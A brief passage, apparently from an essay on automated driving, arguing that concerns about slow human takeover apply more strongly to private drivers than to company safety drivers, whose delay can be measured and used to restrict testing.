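The objection is stronger for private drivers, who have no instructor, no compulsory breaks and no colleague in the next seat. A company can remove a safety driver from motorway tests if their delay is long, but nobody measures a private driver's delay or uses it to restrict where they drive with the automation on.
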